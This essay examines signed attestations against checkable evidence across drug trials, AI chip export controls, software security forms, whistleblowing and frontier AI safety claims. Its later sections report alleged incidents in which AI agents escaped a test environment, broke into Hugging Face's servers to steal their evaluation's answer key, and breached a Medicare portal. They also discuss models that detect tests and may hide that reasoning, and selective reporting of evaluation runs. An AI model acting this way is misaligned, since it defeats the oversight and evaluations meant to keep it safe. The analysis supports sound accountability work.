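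Each system lacks something the other has. European regulators have usually relied on the company's own analysis, and the EMA began testing the routine use of patient-level data only in 2022. An American reviewer is therefore more likely to catch an error in the analysis, while an outside scientist in Europe is more likely to obtain the study report and find what the regulator missed. Neither agency routinely publishes patient-level data, which Le Noury and colleagues needed to count the suicidal patients in Study 329 again. Publishing the study report would not have helped with Tavneos, because the report also left out the first analysis.

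### Knowing what ought to exist

Almost every discovery here began with someone who knew that a piece of evidence should exist. Turner had the FDA's list of 74 trials, and Hayashi noticed eight trials without articles. Public registration gives everyone such a list. The sponsor records the trial, its main outcome and its expected end date before the first patient enrols or soon afterwards. In 2005 leading medical journals began to refuse to publish trials that sponsors had not registered in advance, and the American law followed in 2007.

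A registered outcome is also a commitment that readers can check. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading journals with what the researchers had planned to measure. Only nine trials reported everything as planned. The rest left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so. Editors rejected most of the letters the team sent about these discrepancies, so a register is of limited use if the people in charge don't act on what it shows.

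Registration may also have changed what researchers conclude. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials of heart treatments and supplements funded by an American government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Registration may have contributed to the fall because researchers who have publicly named one main outcome can no longer choose the best of several. Better routine care could also explain part of it, since new treatments are now compared with more effective care.

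ChemoCentryx had registered its Tavneos trial and written down the trial's main outcome and the rules for classifying patients. Once someone had found the first analysis, those documents made it easy to show what had gone wrong. But they couldn't reveal that an earlier analysis existed, because a registry lists trials and not the number of times a company has analysed them. For the same reason, a register of AI evaluations would need to record every run.

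The FDA is now testing earlier access to results in two trials, announced in April 2026, that send it outcomes and other signals in the data as they come in. If ChemoCentryx's trial had worked this way, the agency could have seen the failed result before anyone chose nine patients' outcomes to review again.

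## What is a certificate worth when no one can check it? Export controls and software security

The FDA receives a drug company's data along with its signatures, but American export officials have usually had much less information. When a company sells advanced AI chips abroad, the main evidence of where they will end up is often a document the buyer has signed, and the chips may be in another country by the time anyone checks it. From 2024 until early 2026, the US government also relied partly on signed forms about how vendors had developed the software it bought.

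### Who signs for an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover AI chips and many other goods with both civilian and military uses. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use, as the Justice Department explained in a court filing. The seller can inspect the item but has to rely heavily on the buyer for information about the other three.

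| Document | Who signs | What the signer states |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce licence application | The exporter | The application is accurate, and the exporter will keep to the licence's terms |
| End-use statement | Usually the foreign buyer and the final recipient | Who will use the goods and for what, and that they won't go elsewhere without permission |
| A seller's own compliance form | The buyer | Whatever the seller asks, such as that the goods are not for China |
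| Arms licence application | An "empowered official" of the exporter | The application is truthful, and the company will obey the conditions |

A Justice Department indictment (2010) quotes Form 711, the Commerce Department's standard end-use statement, whose signers certify that the facts are "true and correct to the best of our knowledge". The reference to knowledge weakens this statement less than it would a chief executive's certificate, because a buyer almost certainly knows its own plans.

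The State Department enforces separate rules for weapons exports. These require a company to appoint an empowered official, an employee with real authority in the business who understands the law and the penalties for breaking it. The official must be free to look into any aspect of a proposed export, verify the information in the application, and refuse to sign "without prejudice or other adverse recourse". An AI law could give the same protection to an officer who refuses to sign a safety claim. The Commerce Department rules that cover AI chips don't require such an official.

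### Lying, not looking, and owning up

The Commerce rules forbid making false or misleading statements to officials or concealing material facts from them, whether directly or through someone else, such as the seller. A signed statement also stays in force, so the signer must notify BIS if a material fact or intention later changes. Under a similar rule, a frontier developer that signed a statement about a model's filters and later relaxed them would have to tell the regulator.

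Wilful violations of export controls carry up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose a civil fine of roughly $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For many violations, it doesn't have to prove that anyone knew they were breaking the law.

A seller may generally take the buyer's word unless something looks wrong. BIS publishes a list of warning signs, such as a customer who won't discuss the end use, or a shipping agent named as the final destination. A seller who notices one has to investigate before going ahead. BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from saying what the goods are for. Under the regulations, a seller who is aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and BIS can infer that awareness from the seller's conscious disregard of the facts.

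The buyer's signed certificate also protects the seller. If nothing else looks suspicious, a seller with the certificate on file has a good defence and little legal reason to investigate further.

Exporters must keep their records, including certificates, contracts and correspondence, for five years and produce them if officials ask. The government can therefore get the evidence behind a certificate, but somebody first has to suspect that the certificate is false.

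BIS tries to get that information from the companies. A company that reports its own violation must give a full written account and certify that it is true. In return, BIS's guidelines roughly halve the starting point for the fine if the company reports before the government learns of the violation from someone else. For a serious violation involving $10 million of goods, the maximum starting point would fall from $20 million to $10 million.

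Half off is a weaker incentive than it sounds. If F is the fine and p the chance that the government would otherwise find out, reporting costs F/2 and silence costs p × F on average. Reporting is cheaper only if

p > 1/2.

In practice the incentive is stronger, because BIS closes most self-reported cases with a warning letter or no action, and the Justice Department also offers leniency to companies that come forward. This may persuade a company that has made a mistake to report it, but it won't do much to persuade a smuggler.

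### A false certificate that failed

The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, a March 2026 announcement, describes an unusually clear test of end-use certificates. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, of Atlanta, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company, supposedly for a buyer in Thailand. Six hundred of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not going there. Prosecutors say he and two partners, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, always meant to send them to China.

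In January 2024 English paid more than $20 million towards the order and asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to an email about the compliance review. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and found it "odd" that English had not copied anyone from the Thai company. The chip's manufacturer then tried but failed to verify the Thai end user, and the sale fell through. In April English tried to order another 500 servers for a different Thai company and again signed an End User Certification, but that sale also failed.

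English tried twice despite the signatures, which alerted no one. The seller became suspicious because of a careless email. But the certificate stated that a particular company in Thailand would use the chips, which gave the manufacturer something to check.

### Dummy servers

The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, announced the same month, concerns a far larger scheme that allegedly succeeded. The defendants were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server maker Super Micro Computer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that the three used a company in Southeast Asia as a front to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, then repackaged many of them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. They allegedly shipped at least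 $510 million of servers there in a few weeks of spring 2025 alone.

The defendants allegedly worked with executives at the front company to produce false records that would convince Super Micro the front company was the end user. Prosecutors have not singled out one signer.

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the indictment, which alleges that Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew. According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang then worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases, which made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for its orders.

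For an audit in August 2025, the group allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replicas of the servers. The compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In December, on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

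An inspector who chose a few servers and switched them on would have exposed the replicas. Counting boxes and reading labels tested only things the smugglers could fake.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia. On 8 December the Justice Department announced charges against a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide orders for Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, and for customers in China, according to the Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

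When the Justice Department announced the March cases, it didn't explain what first alerted investigators to either scheme. Prosecutions can't show how often end-use papers are false, because they include only detected schemes, but they do show that false papers can support very large shipments. A Houston businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in 2025 after falsifying shipping documents for at least $160 million of chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. In October 2026, the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* described another alleged scheme that relied on false paperwork and third countries.

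### Moving from promises to checks

On 8 December 2025, the day officials announced the case against Hsu, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, as The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) reports. Each sale needs a government licence, and the government takes 25% of the revenue, according to Gizmodo's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling $2.5 Billion of AI Tech*.

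Under a Commerce rule of January 2026, BIS would judge applications for chips of roughly this power case by case, instead of refusing them by default. Applicants had to certify, among other things, that the exports wouldn't delay orders from American customers and that the buyer had procedures to keep out unauthorised users. An independent American laboratory also had to test the chips' performance before export. The laboratory can confirm a chip's performance, but BIS still depends on the buyer's and seller's word for what happens to it in China.

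Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November 2026 exporters have also needed licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which smugglers allegedly labelled shipments for Malaysia or Singapore. The shipping papers appeared valid, and neither country required a licence at the time, so BIS had no application to review. The licence requirement now lets officials ask about the buyer before the chips leave.

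The rule exempts qualifying buyers if they or their parent company are headquartered in the United States. Smugglers may try to exploit that exemption. In the Houston investigation, conspirators allegedly obtained some chips by pretending the chips were for American customers.

The same rule requires a licence if the exporter has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China. But the exporter doesn't have the customer list, so this part of the rule still depends heavily on what the data centre's operator chooses to disclose.

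Congress is considering going further with the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have some mechanism for verifying their location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and signals from the chips as possible mechanisms. The Commerce Department would choose which to require, and if it chose attestations, the law might only add another promise from companies.

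Predictable inspections could also give smugglers time to prepare. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) raises this objection to the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, which refers to "periodic" audits instead of random ones. Rehman has no legal training, but the Super Micro case supports the point, because the defendants allegedly had time to stage a warehouse for both the company and the government.

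Signals would be harder to fake. In one common design, a trusted computer in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key, much as the processors in hardware-backed audits sign their results, and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip's distance d must satisfy

d ≤ c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. If the trusted computer is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from there. From Bangkok it wouldn't, because the Chinese border is much closer, and the reply would have to come faster. A smuggler can delay a reply but not speed it up, so a chip can look farther away than it is but never nearer. An empty replica couldn't reply at all. The method does assume that nobody can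 extract the key from the chip.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could build them, though it never put this in writing. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for adding a set of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

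### The secure-software form

Federal software policy has gone the other way. In 2020 investigators found that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, whose network software many federal agencies used. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces the government's secure-software form to that attack. In May 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to buy software only from vendors that followed secure development practices. In September 2022 a White House memorandum, M-22-18, told agencies to obtain a signed statement from each vendor, as *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) recounts.

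The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the final attestation form in March 2024. A vendor's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to state that the company built its software in secure environments, made a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy, recorded where components came from, and checked for vulnerabilities. A wilful lie could be a federal crime. A signature was usually enough, though vendors could submit an approved outside assessment instead, and agencies could ask for supporting records.

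In January 2025, days before leaving office, Biden tried to require evidence for software vendors' statements. His order (Federal Register, 2025) called for contract terms that would make vendors send CISA "high-level artifacts", meaning records or summaries of them. CISA would check that every form was complete and continually validate a sample against the records. The government would publish the results, naming the vendors, and the order encouraged the National Cyber Director to refer failures to the Attorney General (King & Spalding, *Biden Administration's Eleventh-Hour Executive Order Imposes New Software Requirements on Companies*).

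Even a small sample would have given vendors something to fear. The order set no rate, but suppose CISA had validated 5% of forms each year, chosen at random. A vendor that filed a false form every year for five years would have had about a 23% chance of facing at least one check:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

The government never found out how well this would work. In June 2025, before the contract terms took effect, President Trump issued an order that deleted the requirements for supporting evidence and validation. The original form stayed in use until 23 January 2026, when White House budget director Russell Vought withdrew the uniform requirement. His memorandum, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), leaves each agency head to decide what assurance to demand.

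In his memorandum, Vought criticised the earlier policy for "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also argued that it had ignored insecure hardware and kept agencies from writing requirements to suit their own risks. TechTarget reported that some vendors had feared detailed lists of software components could reveal sensitive information to attackers and competitors.

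In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner replied for SAFECode, an industry group, that the form wasn't especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly already meet the underlying standard and produce records as it worked. SAFECode's main complaint was that the form covered only some of the standard's practices. Its members are probably better prepared than most vendors, so the form may have been harder on small companies.

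Agencies may still use the form, as Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) points out, and may require more than a signature. SC Media's *The Trump administration's recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* notes that they can demand a list of components by contract. An agency with good security staff might now get better evidence than the form provided, while one without such staff might ask for nothing. Vendors could also face different questions from each agency.

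It was fair to call the form "unproven," because there seems to be no public measure of whether vendors that signed it wrote safer software. Sample checks might have provided one, but the government cancelled them seven months before it dropped the form.

### What the signature is still good for

A certificate that nobody checks can still help to punish someone once the truth comes out. English signed a certificate stating where his own order was going, so proof that he planned to send the servers to China would also prove that he knew the certificate was false. Richard Scrushy, by contrast, could say that he knew of nothing wrong in HealthSouth's accounts.

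Prosecutors still needed other evidence of the plan, and much of what they have presented comes from the group's text messages. In one, Zheng told Kelly not to mention China, and in another he wrote, "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence". The signed certificate makes it harder for English to argue that the destination never came up, or that he didn't realise it mattered.

A signature can also support a civil case. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies products with insecure software and falsely said the products met cybersecurity standards. The settlement didn't establish that the allegations were true. The False Claims Act, the law behind the case, covers reckless statements to the government as well as deliberate lies. A former employee started the case; it didn't come from a government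 review of the company's statements.

But an unchecked certificate does almost nothing to raise p, the chance that someone finds the lie. It may be enough when a customer, a rival or an accident is likely to reveal the truth anyway. Smuggled chips, though, can sit in a data centre for years without anyone outside noticing, and so can an alarming test result on a developer's own servers.

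## Who discovers a false statement

The people who expose false company accounts often have no official duty to look for them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who first revealed each of 216 alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. The study drew most of its cases from shareholder lawsuits, leaving out those that a court dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. Companies often settle without admitting wrongdoing, so not every case was a proven fraud.

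In an earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) reported that employees had revealed 19% of the frauds (17% in the published version), industry regulators 16%, the media 14%, auditors 14% and the SEC only 6%. Most of the remaining cases came from people such as stock analysts, short sellers, customers and competitors. People with an explicit mandate to find fraud revealed 35% of the cases before Sarbanes-Oxley and slightly more than half afterwards.

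Industry regulators found more than twice as many of these frauds as the SEC, which is responsible for policing companies' accounts. Dyck and colleagues attribute this partly to access to information. A regulator that deals with a company all year may notice when the company's published figures don't match what it tells officials.

These are only the frauds that somebody found. To estimate how many stay hidden, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, whose former clients had to find new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny. Suppose a share F of companies commit fraud, whoever audits them. Outsiders find a fraud with probability p at an ordinary company and with a higher probability, r, at a former Andersen client. Dividing the two rates of discovered fraud gives

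(F × p) / (F × r) = p / r.

Since r can't be more than 1, p can't be more than this ratio. For example, if investigators caught fraud at 2% of ordinary companies and 6% of Andersen's former clients, they would normally find at most a third of all frauds.

Dyck and colleagues also estimated roughly a third from the real data, and concluded that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Their method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. "Fraud" again includes alleged misconduct.

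In the invented case used earlier to compare the tools, a lie was worth 4, and attestation alone gave q = 0.5 and L = 20. If p were one third, the expected loss would be about 3.3, so the developer would still gain by lying. The chance of discovery may be even lower for a false safety claim, because a dangerous model can go for years without causing an accident, while a company that invents profits eventually runs short of cash.

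### Who could find a false safety claim

| Possible finder | What they can see | What may keep them quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Tests, logs and arguments in their own area | Fear of losing their jobs or shares; secrecy agreements; not knowing what the company told the regulator |
| Outside evaluators | The models and files the developer shows them | Confidentiality terms; the hope of more work or access |
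| Users | The released model, usually with its safeguards on | Terms of service that forbid attacks on safeguards; fear of helping criminals |
| Campaign groups | Published documents and leaks | Lack of proof; fear of a lawsuit |
| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand | Secrecy rules; too few experts to be sure of a finding |
| Victims of an incident | Their own systems | Embarrassment; not knowing who was responsible |

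Users are well placed to disprove a claim about a public product, such as a claim that its filters block certain requests. But they can't see an internal model or a test the company ran without filters. Campaign groups can't either, though they can compare a company's documents with each other.

### The Midas Project's allegations

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "high" risk in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote in the system card, the safety report published with the model, that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level. The framework called for special safeguards at this level in case a model deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities.

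The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. If so, OpenAI may have broken SB 53's rules that developers must follow their own frameworks and must not make misleading statements.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no definitive test for that ability, but said it had found no sign of it through indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release.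 Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the claim remains an allegation.

An officer who had certified that OpenAI "followed its framework" could have relied on the same ambiguity. Under the rule in the Wilmington Trust case, if a court found OpenAI's reading reasonable, prosecutors would have had to show that the statement was false on that reading too. They would then have needed the evidence on autonomy, which the Midas Project knew only from OpenAI's description.

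The group made a simpler allegation in September. In May OpenAI had published another policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its duty under SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to give each new model risk tiers in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the next three releases, up to GPT-6 Astra, contained no tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework, under which it had published assessments, was the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations.

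Anyone can check whether a system card gives a tier. If it doesn't, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI never assessed the risk or assessed it and left out the result.

### A victim finds out first

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI that the agents had been trying to get the answer key to their own safety evaluation. The officials based their account of the attack on Hugging Face's technical report and press coverage.

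California's Attorney General opened an investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In November the state sued under its unfair competition and nuisance laws. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

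OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If that is right, an officer could have honestly signed a statement in early July that the agents were contained. But if somebody at the company had seen the warning signs and passed them on, the officer might have been lying. Telling these cases apart would require internal messages and logs.

The state alleges that it has had great trouble getting such records. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but won't give details of all the incidents it knows about. If the allegations are true, even a regulator with legal powers may struggle to obtain evidence after an incident, which is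 a good reason to require disclosure in advance.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian government learned of a similar breach only because OpenAI reported it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and texts released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, breaks into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer |
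| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of old tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known about the breach for 83 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it, then at least 29 more to report it. The reporting delay was almost twice the 15 days that California allows for critical safety incidents, although this breach might not meet the law's definition of one.

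Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he called the response "not good enough". He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. By then, the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

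Despite the long wait, the first account seems to have been wrong. The September email said that OpenAI's review had "found no evidence" that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) lists credentials among the things that OpenAI now said the agent had retrieved. The email may have been honest, since it described only what the review had found so far. It would be sensible for a law to require developers to report quickly, correct the report if it proves wrong, and sign only the final version.

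A deadline that starts at discovery also does not make a company look for problems. OpenAI found the June breach because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review old records, and the cost of that review later passed $500,000 a day. A developer that skipped the review to save money would not have found the breach, so it would have had nothing to report.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, covers both sides of the dispute.

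OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three employees it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It gave few details but denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material for work with other companies. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

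The public record doesn't show who is right, and the reported dispute isn't about a false safety claim. But an evaluator depends on employees to explain what the files mean and to mention files it hasn't seen. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, other employees may now say less to evaluators because they're unsure what the company allows. The three researchers said they feared a similar effect on open disagreement inside OpenAI. A law could reduce this uncertainty by listing what staff may always tell an approved examiner, such as which tests exist and whether anyone objected to the results.

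### Protecting and paying people who speak

SB 53 already protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who can investigate or have authority over the employee. It doesn't list outside evaluators, so an employee who reports to METR instead of the state can't count on it.

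Legal protection may also help little if it comes only after the retaliation. Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of the employees named in the fraud cases said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their responsibilities changed. An employee who wins a lawsuit over such treatment may still have spent years without work in a small industry where they are well known.

Rewards can make up for some of that loss. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the American government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. This is fairly strong evidence that money motivates employees to expose fraud, although health care may differ in other ways. Critics worry that rewards encourage baseless accusations, but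 in the 2007 draft Dyck and colleagues found no increase in frivolous suits.

The SEC runs a similar programme, paying 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. If an employee cared only about money, reporting would pay when

c × w × S > K,

where c is the chance that the case succeeds, w the employee's share, S the penalty on the company and K what the employee loses by speaking. Suppose the employee would give up $2 million in pay and shares, the case has an even chance, and the share is 30%. The penalty would then have to exceed about $13 million. A single $1 million fine under SB 53 would make the report worth only $150,000 on average, and it would fall just short of the SEC's threshold. So a reward scheme for AI would need much larger fines or a separate fund.

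Signed attestation makes employees better able to discover and report false statements. An engineer may know that a model scored 80 in a second run in May and assume that management told the regulator. If the engineer then reads an officer's signed statement that no test contradicts the reported score of 31, the engineer knows that the statement is false. The engineer can report this to the Attorney General by quoting the certificate and naming the missing run, without having to argue that the model is dangerous. An employee who told the officer about the run in person can also supply proof that the officer knew about it, which prosecutors usually lack.

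This works only if employees see the certificate. A law could require the company to send the final text to everyone who worked on the tests, even when the public gets a redacted version.

### Officers who would rather not be told

Personal liability can also make employees less likely to speak up inside the company. Suppose the head of testing begins to suspect, a week before a release, that the filters were on during the main biological test. An officer who hears this before signing has to delay the release or risk signing a lie, so officers are better off hearing it afterward, when they have already signed in good faith. Without ordering anyone to keep quiet, they can schedule the review for after the signing or show annoyance at people who raise half-formed doubts, and staff will soon learn to wait until they are certain.

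It is hard to know how often nobody tells the officer that a statement is false, because such cases leave little trace. A reasonable-inquiry rule requires the officer to ask questions, but staff may still give the answers they think the officer wants.

SB 53 partly remedies this. Large developers must let the covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. That makes it harder for an officer to claim ignorance of a problem. But a company can test and release a model within a quarter, so an AI law with a signature requirement should also require the company to give the officer any open reports before signing.

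The law could also set the deadline for reporting an incident from the time any responsible employee learns of it, so that keeping the news from the officer wouldn't delay the deadline. It could let officers correct a certificate without penalty if they act promptly after discovering an error, provided the original statement was honest and followed a proper inquiry. The officer would then have less to fear from doubts raised after signing, and the head of testing would have less reason to withhold them.

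## Applying both tools to evaluation results

An engineer who remembers an alarming second run of a test can contradict an officer's certificate only if the certificate covers second runs. A regulator therefore has to work out which facts can make a true score misleading before it asks for signatures or records. The table lists eight facts that largely determine what a score on a test for a dangerous ability means, and how each can make a model look safer than it is.

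| Fact | How it can flatter the model | What would expose a misstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The tested version is weaker than the released one | The evidence package, if it identifies both versions |
| Prompts and tools | Poor tools hide an ability | The package shows the tools used; a signature can cover better ones that staff knew about |
| Effort spent | A tight limit stops the model early | The package |
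| Number of runs | The developer reports the best of several | A signature that covers all runs, or a log kept from the start |
| Exclusions | The developer drops tasks the model solved | The package, if it includes the dropped tasks |
| Leaked test answers | The model has trained on the attacks it is supposed to resist | A signature, for leaks that staff know about; otherwise neither, unless a reviewer can search the training data |
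| Treatment of cheating | Counting every cheat as a failure hides real ability | The package, because a reviewer can recount |
| Recognition of the test | The model behaves better when it detects a test | The package, if the model writes its suspicion down; otherwise neither |

Where the table lists a signature, it works only if someone who knows better comes forward.

Even the model version can be uncertain. In November 2025 METR was testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that a version it had supplied four days earlier was final. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. An officer who signed for the results on 11 November would have done so honestly, even though the tests might have needed repeating.

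OpenAI warns outside evaluators that the choice of tools can materially change a result. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's usual tools and less than an hour with OpenAI's own Codex tools, although METR couldn't run the two set-ups on exactly the same tasks. A developer that had tried only the Codex tools could have truthfully reported the lower figure.

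A limit on effort can also hide what a model can do. METR allowed the model 32 million tokens per attempt and found that it gained little after the first 5 million, so a higher limit probably wouldn't have raised its score much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) replaced single scores with curves that show performance at several levels of effort, so a reader can see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

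Reasonable exclusions can still change an evaluation's result. METR found seven tasks that were broken or unfair, and leaving them out raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports one coding test using only the 477 tasks the company had validated on its own systems. Because OpenAI disclosed that number, readers can ask about the tasks it left out.

Leaked answers are harder to find because the evidence is in the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports two tests of whether attackers can slip hidden instructions to the model through its tools. OpenAI added that both tests came from data it had also used for training, so they don't show how the model would handle new attacks. A reviewer who had only the transcripts could easily have missed the overlap.

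Neither tool deals well with a model that recognises a test. OpenAI suggests that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, the results should be treated much like those from a leaked test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, looked at the models' written reasoning and found signs that GPT-5.6 Sol suspected an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been less suspicious, or it may have written down less of what it suspected. OpenAI researchers who study this behaviour warn that it may stop appearing in the written reasoning.

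### The best of five runs

Suppose a safety framework lets a developer release a model only if it succeeds on fewer than 20% of 50 hacking tasks, which means at most nine. The model's true success rate is 24%, so it should fail.

If every task in every run is an independent draw, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that one run passes is

P(X ≤ 9) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.24ᵏ × 0.76⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 9, ≈ 0.21.

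The chance that at least one of five runs passes is

1 − (1 − 0.21)⁵ ≈ 0.69.

A team that kept repeating the test until the model passed would need about five runs on average. If the passing run scored 18%, for example, the officer could truthfully sign "the reported score is accurate" even though the company had hidden four failures.

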